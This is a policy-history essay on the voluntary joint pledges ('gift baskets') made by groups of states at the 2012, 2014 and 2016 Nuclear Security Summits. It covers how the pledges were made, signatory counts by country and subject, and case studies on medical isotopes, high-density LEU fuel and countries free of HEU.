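# Gift baskets at the Nuclear Security Summits: joint pledges by groups of states, and whether they suit AI summits

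## What gift baskets were and how they were made

The Nuclear Security Summits were four meetings of world leaders on keeping the ingredients of nuclear weapons away from terrorists. US President Barack Obama announced the first in a speech in Prague in April 2009, along with the aim of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Leaders met in Washington in April 2010, Seoul in March 2012, The Hague in March 2014 and Washington again in spring 2016. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* lists 47 states at the first summit and 53 at each of the next two. Russia did not attend the last. The agenda covered only civilian material, although Rohlfing, in *Nuclear Security Summits*, estimates that military and other non-civilian programmes account for about 83% of the world's weapons-usable stock. Participants made decisions by consensus, and each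 summit ended with a communiqué, a general text that all of them had to accept. From 2012 onwards, groups of participants also signed voluntary joint statements, which diplomats called gift baskets, that went further than the communiqué.

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a uranium bomb. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium with 20% or more is HEU. Below 20% it is low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is of no practical use for a weapon but can run power stations and many research reactors. Rohlfing compares the amount of HEU needed for a bomb to a soccer ball. Jun (2012), in *Road to the 2012 Seoul Nuclear Security Summit*, gives two reasons why civilian HEU is especially worrying. It is far less heavily protected than military HEU, and the simplest HEU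 bomb takes less engineering skill than a plutonium one.

Radioactive sources pose a different danger. Hospitals, factories and laboratories use small quantities of strongly radioactive substances such as caesium-137. These cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but somebody could pack them around ordinary explosives to make a "dirty bomb". Jun expected a dirty bomb to do less damage than a nuclear weapon but to be more likely, because the material is easier to get. The organisers of the 2010 summit set the subject aside, but the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear power plant in Japan put it back on the agenda for the 2012 summit.

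The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance on protecting this material and sends experts to review a country's arrangements if the country asks, but it cannot make any country follow the guidance. Piet de Klerk, the Dutch official who prepared the Hague summit, told Davenport and Horner (2013), in *Securing the 2014 Summit*, that each state decides whether to follow even recommendations adopted by consensus, and that the Netherlands had turned some down. There was also little binding law, so the summits relied largely on pledges. Jun counted only two treaties on nuclear security, and an amendment extending one of them from international transport to material in domestic use and storage did not enter into force until 2016.

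### Communiqué, house gift, gift basket

In 2010 individual states made the specific pledges. The American hosts encouraged each leader to bring a "house gift", a promise about that state's own actions. Ukraine, for instance, promised to give up all its HEU and did so by March 2012. Laura Holgate, who led the US preparations, told Suzuki, in *Nuclear Security Policy of the Obama Administration*, that officials in Washington asked what the most useful step would be for each country, then drew up a wish list and pursued it bilaterally. An item might be a treaty ratification, money for the IAEA, a regulatory change or the removal of the country's own material.

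A house gift needed nobody else's agreement and the communiqué needed everybody's. A gift basket needed the agreement of those who signed it. One of the Seoul baskets makes the difference easy to see, because its signatories began by quoting the communiqué on the same subject, the protection of sensitive nuclear information. The text is in The White House's *Nuclear Security Summit, Seoul, March 2012* (2012). In the communiqué, all participants "encourage States to" strengthen their management of such information, improve cyber security at nuclear facilities, promote a security culture and support the IAEA in producing better guidance. Thirty-one of them then declared "our further commitment" and added a list of actions. These included:

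- a national exercise to find strengths and weaknesses in how the country handles nuclear information;
- national guidance on grading such information, including what the public may see;
- laws or regulations, where necessary, to vet all nuclear industry staff to a high standard;
- government controls on the export of nuclear knowledge from universities.

This is much more concrete than the communiqué, though the change of verb from "encourage" to "commit" makes the difference look larger than it was. The signatories committed to "some or all" of thirteen such items, "as appropriate to our national contexts", so a state could keep its word by doing one of them.

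The gap was wider on HEU. The Seoul participants as a whole encouraged states that could do so to announce, by the end of 2013, voluntary steps to minimise its use. In a gift basket at the same summit, Belgium, France and the Netherlands reaffirmed that they would convert their production of medical isotopes to processes without HEU by 2015, subject to regulatory approval. The United States pledged to keep supplying them with HEU in the meantime. The gift basket named the producers and set a date and a condition that an outsider could check.

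Neither kind of pledge had legal force. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) calls them politically binding. A head of state or senior official made each promise in front of other leaders, who could expect to hear about it two years later.

### From a draft to a signed statement

The procedure developed around the planning meetings for the communiqué. Each leader appointed a "sherpa", a senior official who could speak for the leader and get decisions carried out at home, and a deputy, the "sous-sherpa". Before the Seoul summit, these officials met in Buenos Aires in November 2010 and then in Vienna, Seoul, Helsinki and New Delhi, with one more session planned in Seoul three days before the leaders arrived. South Korea, as host, drafted the communiqué, and the others negotiated over it from June 2011. According to Jun, they still disagreed on a few paragraphs after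 the New Delhi meeting in January 2012. Some sherpas had also resisted adding radioactive sources to the agenda before a consensus formed in favour.

A gift basket went through a much simpler process. One state, the lead state, drafted a text on a subject it cared about. During the preparations for The Hague, de Klerk gave lead states time at the sherpa meetings to present their plans. Other delegations could comment there, and the lead state could look for support, but Cann and colleagues note that much of this work happened outside the formal planning.

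As chairman, De Klerk was responsible for the communiqué, which required consensus. When he heard a new proposal, he first considered whether it could go into that text. If some country plainly could not accept it, he judged it "more for a gift basket". So many baskets, at least in 2014, probably covered subjects that some participating country had already rejected or was sure to reject. Others were separate because they concerned only a few states, such as the joint work of Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States on securing a former Soviet nuclear test site.

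The lead state then had to recruit others. In October 2013 de Klerk described a plan with the United States and South Korea for states to promise to carry out IAEA recommendations. He said, "We try to build a group of countries that will commit to that goal". By the summit five months later, 32 others had joined the three leaders. Recruitment had been harder in Seoul in 2012, when the idea was new. De Klerk recalled that a number of countries wanted nothing to do with it, since they had no time to study the texts and would not sign something they were uncomfortable with. A state may therefore be missing from a 2012 list because it lacked time to study the text, not necessarily because it disagreed.

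By 2016 the roles had settled somewhat. *Canada's commitments to the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit 'gift baskets'*, from the Prime Minister of Canada, lists two baskets that Canada was jointly leading, one with Spain and South Korea and one with the United Kingdom, separately from 15 that it was only co-sponsoring. Co-sponsoring could involve little work, because a co-sponsor subscribed to a text that another government had written and would ideally look after.

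Finally, the group released its statement at the summit, usually with the signatories' names underneath. States that had not signed did not need to approve it.

Cann and colleagues found almost no rules for gift baskets. Any participant could start one, nobody had defined what it should accomplish, and the only real requirement was that other countries support it. Some groups therefore used a basket to describe work they were already doing elsewhere, some to express support for a general aim, and a few to promise precise technical projects. The lack of rules also let states raise issues the organisers wanted to avoid. The American organisers had tried to keep nuclear disarmament off the agenda, but in 2014 a group of states frustrated by the slow pace of disarmament put their view into a gift basket. Holgate called it a "cri de coeur", more a declaration than a plan of action. Gill (2020),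 who had been India's sherpa, describes the gift basket as a double-edged sword for this reason in *The 2014 Nuclear Security Summit at The Hague*.

Countries did not have to report on their progress. At an early planning meeting for the Seoul summit, they rejected a proposed template for reporting even on their national pledges, and objected to accounting for promises that were not binding. Even so, more than 90% of participants issued voluntary national progress reports in 2012 and again in 2014. For the baskets, follow-up depended on the lead state. The United Kingdom, which led the statement on information security, asked its signatories for progress reports before the Hague summit and published updates on 21 states, according to Arms Control Today's *Summit 'Gift Baskets' Seen As Key* (2014). But de Klerk said that some of the Seoul baskets "do not have much life in them" because their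 backers had set them up for the summit and the energy faded when it ended. More than half of the 2014 baskets updated a statement from 2012, and in one case the lead passed to a state that had not signed the earlier version.

### Where the idea came from

There is only weak evidence that Shawn Gallagher, then a director on the US National Security Council, invented the gift basket. Wikipedia credits Gallagher, citing a briefing that Gallagher and others gave to reporters during the Seoul summit. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jay Carney*, Gallagher said that before the 2010 summit countries had come forward with things they wanted to do individually, and that over the following two years this had evolved "into a collective action". Gallagher had worked on this change, but described it without claiming to have invented the gift basket.

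Other officials do not name an inventor. Gary Samore, who managed the summits in Obama's first term, is the closest to an authoritative source. *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey 2016) quotes his explanation that a summit was valuable mainly as an "action forcing event". Leaders wanted to arrive with achievements to display, he explained, which led to house gifts and "eventually" gift baskets. De Klerk, who was not in Seoul and heard the story from others, understood that the term came up shortly before that summit as a way to inject more enthusiasm. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summits* says Holgate was responsible for designing the summits' format, content and process. That would include the baskets, but it does not establish who first proposed one.

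The gift basket most likely grew out of the American house gifts, fairly late in the preparations for Seoul. Samore's and Holgate's staff, including Gallagher, are the obvious candidates for having devised it, but South Korea was drafting the communiqué and chairing the meetings, and could have helped. The terminology was certainly unsettled at first. Scoop (2012) published remarks in which a speaker just back from Seoul listed "gift baskets" and "joint statements" as if they were different things.

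It is clearer why states offered gift baskets than who wrote them. De Klerk expected new baskets to appear as the Hague summit approached and leaders began asking what they could offer. For a state with HEU to remove or a reactor to convert, doing so was an obvious house gift. Many participants had no such material, so a joint statement on smuggling or training was a convenient offer for them.

### The minilateral bargain

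Political scientists call this kind of cooperation minilateral, meaning that a small or self-selected group of states reaches an agreement, rather than all the states concerned. The best-known version of the idea comes from a 2009 essay by Moisés Naím, then editor of *Foreign Policy*. Naím argued that talks among nearly all the world's states kept failing, and that governments should instead gather the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a given problem.

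The summits themselves came close to this model. Holgate writes in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that the roughly 50 countries invited held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable HEU and plutonium, and that Obama wanted a group small enough for a meaningful discussion, outside United Nations procedures. But it was hard to keep the group small. Jun writes that Washington first meant to invite about 20 states, had 37 by September 2009 and ended with 47. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* says that the enlarged summit was too big for intimate policy discussion, and that many attendees thought the most substantive commitments were in the gift baskets.

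The gift baskets were smaller groups of states within a summit that had grown too large. Naím's group consists of the states that matter most to the problem, whereas a gift basket consists of the states willing to sign, and the two lists can be quite different.

With fewer countries signing, the lead state could get a stronger text. A European official who had been in The Hague told Arms Control Today that consensus on the communiqué had required compromise, while the joint statements let countries "go beyond the least common denominator". Rohlfing adds that a basket lets a government take the lead on a subject it cares about, as Norway did in 2016 with a draft on civilian HEU, and lets a group try a bold idea that others can join when they are ready. De Klerk also hoped that others would follow, "at the time of the summit or later".

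Tobey argues that such a bargain should work better for nuclear security than for most subjects. A country that guards its uranium better is somewhat safer whatever the others do, while one that cuts its carbon emissions or its weapons alone may lose out to rivals that do not. Guarding uranium also costs little next to the budget of most nuclear programmes. States therefore had little to fear from signing first.

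This seems right about the signatories, but it does not cover the states that did not sign. Holgate and Jun both stress that nuclear security is only as good as its weakest link, because a thief needs only one badly guarded site and the damage would not stop at that country's border. If the states with the worst-guarded material do not sign, much of the danger remains even if the others raise their own standards a long way. Rohlfing reports that critics made this objection at the time and warned against a piecemeal approach when a single theft could be decisive. Rohlfing answers that gift baskets were never a substitute for commonly agreed measures and need such measures alongside them.

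A second doubt is that the states that do sign may mostly contribute what they find easy, if each contributes what its circumstances permit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits Welcoming Strangers Bearing Gifts* calls tailored pledges a pragmatic approach to global governance, but leaves open whether they lead to sustained and growing effort or mainly prompt states to pick "low-hanging fruit".

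## How many gift baskets there were and who signed them

Groups of states issued 45 gift baskets: 13 in Seoul in 2012, 14 in The Hague in 2014 and 18 in Washington in 2016. Some sources give other totals. The term has no agreed definition, so the count depends on how one treats annexes, statements by only two governments, and statements from partnerships that existed before the summits.

### Why the counts differ

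The Arms Control Association counts 21 gift baskets for 2016. The official list, the Nuclear Security Summit's *2016 Gift Baskets* (2016), also has 21 entries, but three are attachments to other entries: an appendix on reporting, a set of best practices for shipping, and guides to moving nuclear material by air, rail, road and sea. That leaves 18, which is also the figure in *A Sustained Focus on Nuclear Security* (2016). A statement on the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a partnership of more than 80 states co-chaired by the United States and Russia, could count as a nineteenth. The Initiative had a statement at all three summits, and the usual counts for 2012 and 2014 include it. The organisers published the 2016 version, *Joint Statement on the Contributions of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism*, but left it off the list of gift baskets.

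The Association counts 14 gift baskets for 2014. The official list, the Nuclear Security Summit's *2014 Gift Baskets*, also has 14 entries, but the totals match only by coincidence, because the list includes a report on an exercise and omits a statement on reactor fuel that the organisers put on a separate page.

*Nuclear Security Summit Joint Commitments* (Contreras, 2014), a tally for the Belfer Center, implies a total of 18, since the United States signed 16 and abstained from only two. This is higher than the Association's 14 probably because the tally includes two-country statements. The Nuclear Security Summit's separate page, *2014 Joint Statements*, lists five that the United States made separately with Belgium, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Adding these to the 14 gives 19, which is one too many, but leaving out one of the 14 matches the totals that Contreras gives for every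 country named in the tally. The missing statement must be one that all seven of the most active signatories had signed. It could be the one on information security, model legislation, forensics or UN Security Council Resolution 1540, since the totals fit any of them equally well. Two-country statements were not open to other participants, so 14 is the better count of gift baskets.

Most sources count 13 gift baskets at the 2012 Seoul summit, but their lists are not all the same. The Association's overview includes a plan by Canada, Mexico and the United States to convert a Mexican research reactor. The March 2014 report by Cann and colleagues omits that plan and includes a statement by the Global Partnership, a group of donor governments that pays for securing dangerous materials. Counting both gives 14, the number that the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported.

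Counts of signatories also vary, usually by one. The White House's *Joint Statement on National Legislation Implementation Kit on Nuclear Security* (2012) names 18 governments supporting an Indonesian initiative, so the total is 18 or 19 depending on whether Indonesia is counted. The table below includes lead states but leaves out organisations such as Interpol, states outside the summits, and states that joined later. For 2012 and 2014 it follows the lists in Cann and colleagues. For 2016 it follows the published statements, except for the fuel bank, detection and the Contact Group, where the source is the Association. A dash in a year's column means there was no gift basket on that subject, and "issued" means there was one but the number of signatories is uncertain. A dash under "Lead state" means no leader is identified.

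| Subject | Lead state | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | United Kingdom | 31 | 35 | – |
| Model legislation | Indonesia | 19 | 29 | – |
| Radioactive sources | Germany (2012), United States (2014), France (2016) | 24 | 23 | issued |
| Transport security | Japan | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| High-density LEU reactor fuel | – | 4 | 5 | issued |
| Nuclear smuggling | Jordan | 19 | 20 | 37 |
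| Training centres | United States (2012), Italy (2014) | 24 | 31 | 28 |
| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | Russia and United States | 6 | 7 | – |
| Medical isotopes without HEU | – | 4 | – | – |
| Global Partnership | – | 22 | – | – |
| Semipalatinsk test site | – | 3 | – | – |
| Outreach to states outside the summits | – | 7 | – | – |
| Nuclear terrorism | – | 3 | – | – |
| Maritime supply chain | United States (2014), United Kingdom (2016) | – | 13 | issued |
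| Applying IAEA guidance | Netherlands, South Korea, United States | – | 35 | – |
| Countries free of HEU | – | – | 12 | – |
| Resolution 1540 | Canada and South Korea (2014) | – | 32 | 36 |
| Nuclear forensics | Netherlands (2014), Australia (2016) | – | 24 | 30 |
| "In larger security" (military material, disarmament) | Brazil | – | 15 | 16 |
| Minimising civilian HEU | Norway | – | – | 22 |
| Insider threats | United States | – | – | 27 |
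| Cyber security | – | – | – | 29 |
| Certified training for managers | Canada | – | – | 12 |
| Consolidated reporting | – | – | – | 17 |
| IAEA fuel bank | – | – | – | 18 |
| National detection systems | Finland | – | – | 23 |
| Preparedness for nuclear terrorism | – | – | – | 24 |
| Nuclear Security Contact Group | – | – | – | 40 |

The average gift basket grew from 13 signatories in 2012 to 20 in 2014, and the 15 baskets from 2016 with known totals averaged 25. Seven of the 13 baskets in 2012 had seven or fewer signatories. Several of those were practical projects in which each state had a task, such as supplying uranium, making it into fuel or testing the fuel in a reactor. By 2016 most baskets were general statements that almost any participant could have signed.

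### Who signed in 2012 and 2014

Of the 53 participants in Seoul, 42 signed at least one statement. Cann and colleagues, writing for the Association, give this total, and it matches the signatories they list under each statement. The Association's overview gives 48, which looks like a mistake. Replacing the Global Partnership statement with the Mexican reactor project does not change the total. Late signatures don't explain the gap either, because of the three states that Cann and colleagues report joining the information security statement after the summit, only Romania had signed nothing before. The 11 participants that signed nothing in Seoul were Argentina, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, India, Romania, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

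In 2014 the number rose to 46. Contreras's totals, with the American two-country statements included, put the United States first with 16 and South Korea second with 11. On the Association's 14 gift baskets alone, the two tie at 12. This is how all 53 participants compare on that basis, counting from the lists in Cann and colleagues:

| Gift baskets signed in 2014 | Participants |
|---|---|
| 12 | South Korea, United States |
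| 10 | Georgia, Netherlands, United Kingdom |
| 9 | Australia, Canada, Hungary, Japan, Kazakhstan, Sweden, Turkey |
| 8 | Chile, Czech Republic, France, Morocco, Spain, United Arab Emirates |
| 7 | Germany, Italy, Philippines, Romania |
| 6 | Algeria, Lithuania, Mexico, New Zealand, Vietnam |
| 5 | Belgium, Finland, Indonesia, Israel, Malaysia, Norway, Ukraine |
| 2 to 4 | Argentina, Armenia, Brazil, Denmark, Jordan, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland |
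| 1 | Egypt, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa |
| 0 | Azerbaijan, China, Gabon, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Thailand |

About half the participants signed six or more gift baskets, so support was broad. But some of the states that mattered most for nuclear security rarely signed. Eight participants had nuclear weapons (counting Israel, which does not confirm having them). Between them, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel signed 35 times, while Russia, Pakistan, China and India signed twice. Contreras points out that Russia had more nuclear material than any other country, and that Pakistan faced the deadliest terrorist threat and had the fastest-growing stockpile.

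Neither Russia nor Pakistan used a gift basket to accept a new standard for guarding its own material. In 2014 Russia signed only the statement of the Global Initiative, which it led jointly with the United States. In 2012 it had signed that statement, the Global Partnership's, and the one on Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site that it was already helping to secure. Pakistan signed only the statement on training centres, at both summits, and was building such a centre itself.

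### What changed in 2016

Four of the seven states that signed no gift baskets in 2014 signed at least one in 2016. China signed at least four of the Nuclear Security Summit's 2016 statements: the *Joint Statement on Countering Nuclear Smuggling*, the *Joint Statement on Cyber Security*, the *Joint Statement on Nuclear Training and Support Centres* and the *Joint Statement on Promoting Full and Universal Implementation of UNSCR 1540 (2004)*. Nigeria signed at least six. Thailand signed at least nine, including two with fairly few signatories, the *Joint Statement on Certified Training* and the *Joint Statement on Nuclear Terrorism Preparedness and Response*.

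It is unclear whether India signed the gift basket on training centres. Gill, who spoke for India, told reporters during the summit that India would join three gift baskets, on smuggling, training centres and the Contact Group. According to NDTV, India had refrained from joining any until then. It would also join the "Trilateral Initiative", the 2014 pledge to apply IAEA guidance, which by then was open to any IAEA member. But India is not among the 28 signatories of the published statement on training centres. It may have signed after the text was final, or changed its mind.

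China did not commit itself to much. The cyber security signatories agreed to take part in two workshops "as resources permit", and those supporting training centres intended to act "within available resources". Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to adopt laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, already bound China. India took a larger step by joining the Trilateral Initiative, because that pledge concerns a country's own security rules.

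The smuggling statement became easier to sign in 2016. The 2012 and 2014 texts set out which signatories had passed laws, run workshops or shared information, and which would do more before the next summit. The 2014 text showed, for example, that 15 of its 20 signatories had promised to review their smuggling laws. The 2016 text instead listed nine things that national efforts "may include", without naming a country for any of them. The number of signatories rose from 20 to 37, and the newcomers included China, India, Nigeria and Thailand. The looser wording probably helped, but some countries may also have signed because this was the last summit and their last chance to sign in front of other leaders. Similarly, the *Joint Statement on Forensics in Nuclear Security* (2016) had 30 signatories, six more than in 2014, and each had to commit to only "one or more" of four items.

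Russia did not attend in 2016 and signed none of the gift baskets. It was still in at least one of the partnerships they drew on, the Global Initiative, which had chosen Russia and the United States to remain co-chairs until 2019. Pakistan attended, but its name is not on the 2016 statement on training centres, the only subject on which it had signed a gift basket before.

### Why states stayed out

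Governments rarely explained why they had not signed, so the totals combine several reasons for not signing, some of which had nothing to do with opposition.

Some states did not sign because they were not eligible. Only countries that had got rid of their highly enriched uranium could sign the 2014 statement by countries free of it, one of the two gift baskets that the United States did not sign. The isotope and reactor fuel projects needed states with particular factories or reactors. Another reason was lack of time, which de Klerk blamed for some of the gaps in 2012.

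Other absences are hard to explain as decisions of principle. Thailand signed three statements in 2012, none in 2014 and at least nine in 2016, which looks more like a lapse than an objection. On radioactive sources, nine of the 24 signatories from 2012 did not sign in 2014, and eight other states did. The 2014 text was stricter, with a deadline for securing the most dangerous sources, which could have deterred some of the nine. But Cann and colleagues found no clear reasons for such changes and suggest that they may reflect how improvised the process was. Lists could also change within a year. In 2016, 22 states including Indonesia subscribed to the gift basket on civilian HEU, but the statement the IAEA published listed only 21, without Indonesia. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *More than twenty states commit to minimize HEU in civilian applications* (2017) suggests that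 Indonesia may have seen no need to sign because it had already removed all its HEU.

Disagreement over military material is better documented. The statement "In larger security" asked states with nuclear weapons to be more open about how they protected their stockpiles. It had 15 signatories in 2014 and 16 in the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on In Larger Security* (2016), but no state with nuclear weapons signed either version. It was the only statement that Egypt and South Africa signed in 2014. Some governments also prepared a fairly modest statement for 2016 on the steps each was taking to secure its military material. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, reports that several countries would not sign even that.

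India's own account explains only why it joined. Gill called the Trilateral Initiative's members countries "committed to holding the bar high on nuclear security", and described the other three baskets as priority areas. India already had a centre that matched the training centres basket, and the summits' work would continue in the Contact Group. Like Russia and Pakistan before it, India seems to have preferred statements that fitted something it was doing or a group it wanted to be in. We can only guess why India abstained earlier, or why China and Saudi Arabia did. Contreras notes that India had been secretive about how it protected its nuclear material, which would make joint pledges on the subject unattractive, but that is an outsider's reading.

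### What leading a basket gave a state

The lead states were mostly American allies and partners, but not all were large nuclear powers. Jordan signed only two gift baskets in 2014 and led one of them. It had proposed the smuggling statement in 2012, set up a national counter-smuggling team under its armed forces in September 2013, and invited all the signatories to a workshop at the Dead Sea the following February. Jordanian officials also visited France, Lithuania and the United States to learn how they countered smuggling. Jordan gained expert contacts and a prominent role on a subject that mattered to it. It was still the statement's sponsor when the number of signatories reached 37.

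Indonesia got a product with its name on it. With VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that helps countries put treaties into law, it produced a model nuclear security law and a set of guides in six languages. More than a dozen states asked VERTIC to compare their own laws with the model. An American lawyer told Arms Control Today that the kit would not help many of the countries that had yet to ratify the main treaty amendment, since some of them already had suitable legislation. But the basket recruited well, with ten states joining in 2014 and none leaving. One of the ten was Brazil, which had signed nothing in 2012 and whose only other signature in 2014 was on "In larger security". Brazil may have found it easier to follow Indonesia than to follow the United States, although a kit that nobody had to use was also easy to support.

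The Netherlands used its lead role to spread the work of a national institute. The Netherlands Forensics Institute had begun preparing its basket before the 2012 summit, and by 2014 it had finished tools to present, including a dictionary of more than 300 terms with contributions from over two dozen countries. Italy had a more modest role. It took over the statement on training centres from the United States, and the IAEA already ran the network of centres that the statement supported.

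The United States also handed over the lead on two other subjects, both of which it had led in 2014. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Joint Statement on High-Density Fuel Development*, part of a collection from the 2016 summit, names France as the sponsor on radioactive sources and the United Kingdom as the sponsor on maritime security. This gave other governments a stake in the subjects, which must have been useful to Washington as the summits came to an end.

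Gift baskets also gave leaders something to announce. Canada's Prime Minister, Stephen Harper, presented the 2014 statement on Resolution 1540, which Canada led with South Korea. Six weeks later Rishchynski (2014), in *Letter dated 6 May 2014 from the Permanent Representative of Canada*, asked the UN to issue it as a Security Council document. Norway listed its HEU basket first among its achievements in its *National Statement* (2016), and wrote that it was "proud to present" it. In December, after the summit, Norway (2016) announced that the IAEA would circulate the basket's text to all its members, and offered to host a conference in 2018 to review what the signatories had done.

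## Pledges to reduce the use of highly enriched uranium

Norway's basket followed three others on civilian HEU. In 2012 Belgium, France, the Netherlands and the United States pledged to convert European production of medical isotopes away from HEU. At the same summit Belgium, France, South Korea and the United States agreed to develop a denser low-enriched uranium fuel for research reactors. In 2014 twelve countries that had got rid of all their HEU signed a statement about it.

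The work left after signing varied a lot. The isotope producers had to change their factories by a set date. The fuel partners had to solve a research problem but had no deadline. The twelve HEU-free countries had finished before they signed. The countries that joined Norway's pledge accepted a general plan, most of it conditional on what was feasible, and agreed to set up voluntary yearly reports.

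### Medical isotopes

Hospitals use technetium-99m, a short-lived radioactive substance, in millions of diagnostic scans a year. It forms when molybdenum-99 (Mo-99) decays. Half of any batch of Mo-99 decays within 66 hours, so producers can't stockpile it and have to keep making more. They place small pieces of uranium, called targets, in a research reactor, where some of the uranium-235 atoms split. About 6% of those splits yield Mo-99. After some days, the producers remove the targets, dissolve them and extract the Mo-99 chemically.

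For decades the large producers used HEU targets, because a target with more uranium-235 yields more Mo-99. Only a few per cent of the uranium-235 splits, so the leftover uranium is still HEU and also needs guarding. Conversion means switching to LEU targets. A gram of LEU contains less than a quarter as much uranium-235 as a gram of weapons-grade uranium, so the producer has to fit more uranium into each target or irradiate more targets. The chemical plant must then handle the extra uranium, and both nuclear and medicines regulators have to approve the result.

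The four signatories controlled most of what had to change in Europe. Cann and colleagues report that two companies, Covidien in the Netherlands and the National Institute for Radioelements (IRE) in Belgium, made about half the world's Mo-99. French firms manufactured the targets, and the United States supplied the enriched uranium. The United States also had leverage that few lead states had on any subject. A 2013 law, the American Medical Isotopes Production Act, provided for restricting and then ending exports of HEU for isotope production by 2020, so the European producers were going to lose their supplier.

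In early 2015, the year of the deadline, Belgian officials said that IRE was on schedule. The Dutch plant was already late. An official of Mallinckrodt, which Covidien had spun off to run its pharmaceutical business, had told a meeting at the White House that the new target was 2017. The coordinator of the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project, a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, attended the meeting, and the group publicised the delay shortly before the Hague summit.

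In a letter to the Dutch foreign minister in January 2014, the Texas group's coordinator and colleagues largely blamed the delay on Mallinckrodt's refusal of American money and technical help. Dutch and American officials denied this and blamed technical problems. The Dutch sherpa said the government had followed every stage of the work and was "absolutely convinced" that the company was doing what it needed to do. American officials said in December 2014 that technical problems had caused delays of up to two years.

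The two explanations are compatible, since a company that turns down help may take longer to solve a technical problem. The officials also had a reason to defend a partner in their own pledge. But later events favour their account. The Dutch plant, by then owned by Curium, completed its conversion in early 2018. IRE had worked closely with the United States on research and investment studies and had sent it quarterly reports, yet it did not finish converting its Belgian plant until about 2023. If refusing American help had been the main obstacle, the Belgian plant would probably have finished first.

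By then the original deadline had been replaced. In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Gift Basket on Minimizing and Eliminating the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2016), the summit text of Norway's statement, subscribers set the end of 2017 as the deadline for using only LEU targets, "where technically possible". They also agreed to stop importing and exporting Mo-99 made with HEU, unless an expert group at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency judged that the world could not make enough without HEU. Belgium did not subscribe, but the Netherlands did and narrowly missed the new deadline.

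All the major producers had converted by March 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), an account of a symposium held in Oslo that month. At the turn of the century the industry used about 40 to 50 kg of HEU a year, more than enough for one bomb, and by 2026 it used none. The four governments kept their promise, but years late. The delay was easy to see because they had named a date and the producers were few and well known.

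### A denser fuel for research reactors

Research reactors produce neutrons, which scientists use to study materials, test reactor parts and make isotopes. The most powerful ones get an intense flow of neutrons from a small core, which HEU makes possible because it contains a lot of uranium-235 in a small volume.

Suppose a reactor uses uranium enriched to 93% and its operator wants to switch to 19.75%, just under the limit for LEU. To keep the same amount of uranium-235, the operator needs about 4.7 times as much uranium (93 / 19.75) in the same volume. In practice it takes slightly more, because the added uranium-238 absorbs some neutrons. Many low-powered reactors have room for this or can use existing LEU fuels. Compact high-performance cores usually can't do either, so they need a new fuel with much more uranium per cubic centimetre. The leading candidate is an alloy of uranium and molybdenum,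 which is dense and holds up fairly well in a reactor.

The four partners of 2012 divided the work into steps:

1. The United States supplied South Korea with 110 kg of LEU.
2. South Korea turned it into 100 kg of uranium-molybdenum powder.
3. The French manufacturer AREVA-CERCA received the powder to make into fuel.
4. France and Belgium were to test the fuel in their high-performance reactors, after which experts would judge whether it was practical to produce.

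This pledge was closer to a joint engineering project than to a diplomatic statement. Each partner depended on the one before, and an outsider could tell which step they had reached. Germany joined in 2014. The Europeans worked on coated particles of the alloy spread through aluminium, while the Americans worked on solid alloy foils, so a failure in one design did not have to stop the other.

The first two steps went to plan, but by March 2015 a European fuel test had failed. According to Cann and colleagues, the partners had to go back to miniature fuel plates before trying medium-sized and full-sized ones again, and South Korea agreed to supply any extra powder they needed. The failure didn't break the pledge, because the partners had undertaken to develop and test a fuel and share the benefits, without guaranteeing that it would work or setting a date for converting a reactor.

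According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, experts in 2006 still doubted whether high-performance reactors could run on LEU. By the 2026 symposium they had largely settled this, at least for new reactors, which can be designed around LEU, for instance with a larger core. The fuel partners were working on the harder problem of converting existing reactors whose cores are already as small as they can be.

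Some of those reactors still depend on HEU. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) reports that Germany had 0.42 tonnes of HEU in research reactors at the end of 2024, up from 0.39 tonnes a year earlier. Germany still had HEU in its reactors after ten years as a partner in the fuel project. The collaboration may still have been useful, since the partners needed test results, including bad ones, to find a fuel that works. But the fuel statement has led to much less conversion than the isotope statement, probably because the technical problem was harder and there was no deadline or export ban behind it.

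### Countries already free of HEU

Twelve countries signed the 2014 statement by HEU-free countries: Chile, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Georgia, Hungary, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Sweden, Turkey, Ukraine and Vietnam. They pointed to a trend away from civilian HEU, thanked the United States, Russia and the IAEA for helping to remove it, and encouraged other countries to do the same before the 2016 summit. Kazakhstan and Singapore joined them in welcoming such efforts.

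The dates that Cann and colleagues give show how early many of them had got rid of their HEU:

| When the country became free of HEU | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before President Obama announced the summits in April 2009 | Denmark, Georgia, South Korea, Sweden |
| Between the announcement and the first summit in April 2010 | Romania, Turkey, Chile |
| Between the first summit and the end of 2013 | Mexico, Ukraine, Czech Republic, Vietnam, Hungary |

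Seven of the twelve were therefore free of HEU before the first summit. Chile's removal was announced only a month before it, so the summit preparations may have affected the timing. The statement mainly recorded what these countries had already done, and it did not require any signatory to remove anything.

The pledge could still have been useful, because a list of a dozen countries that run their research programmes without HEU weakens the argument that a modern nuclear programme needs it. Signing also gave governments some public credit, and the signatories noted that giving up the material saves money on guarding it. Ukraine has since become a strong example of the security benefit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that if Ukraine's HEU had still been there, facilities holding weapons-usable material could have been caught in the fighting with Russia.

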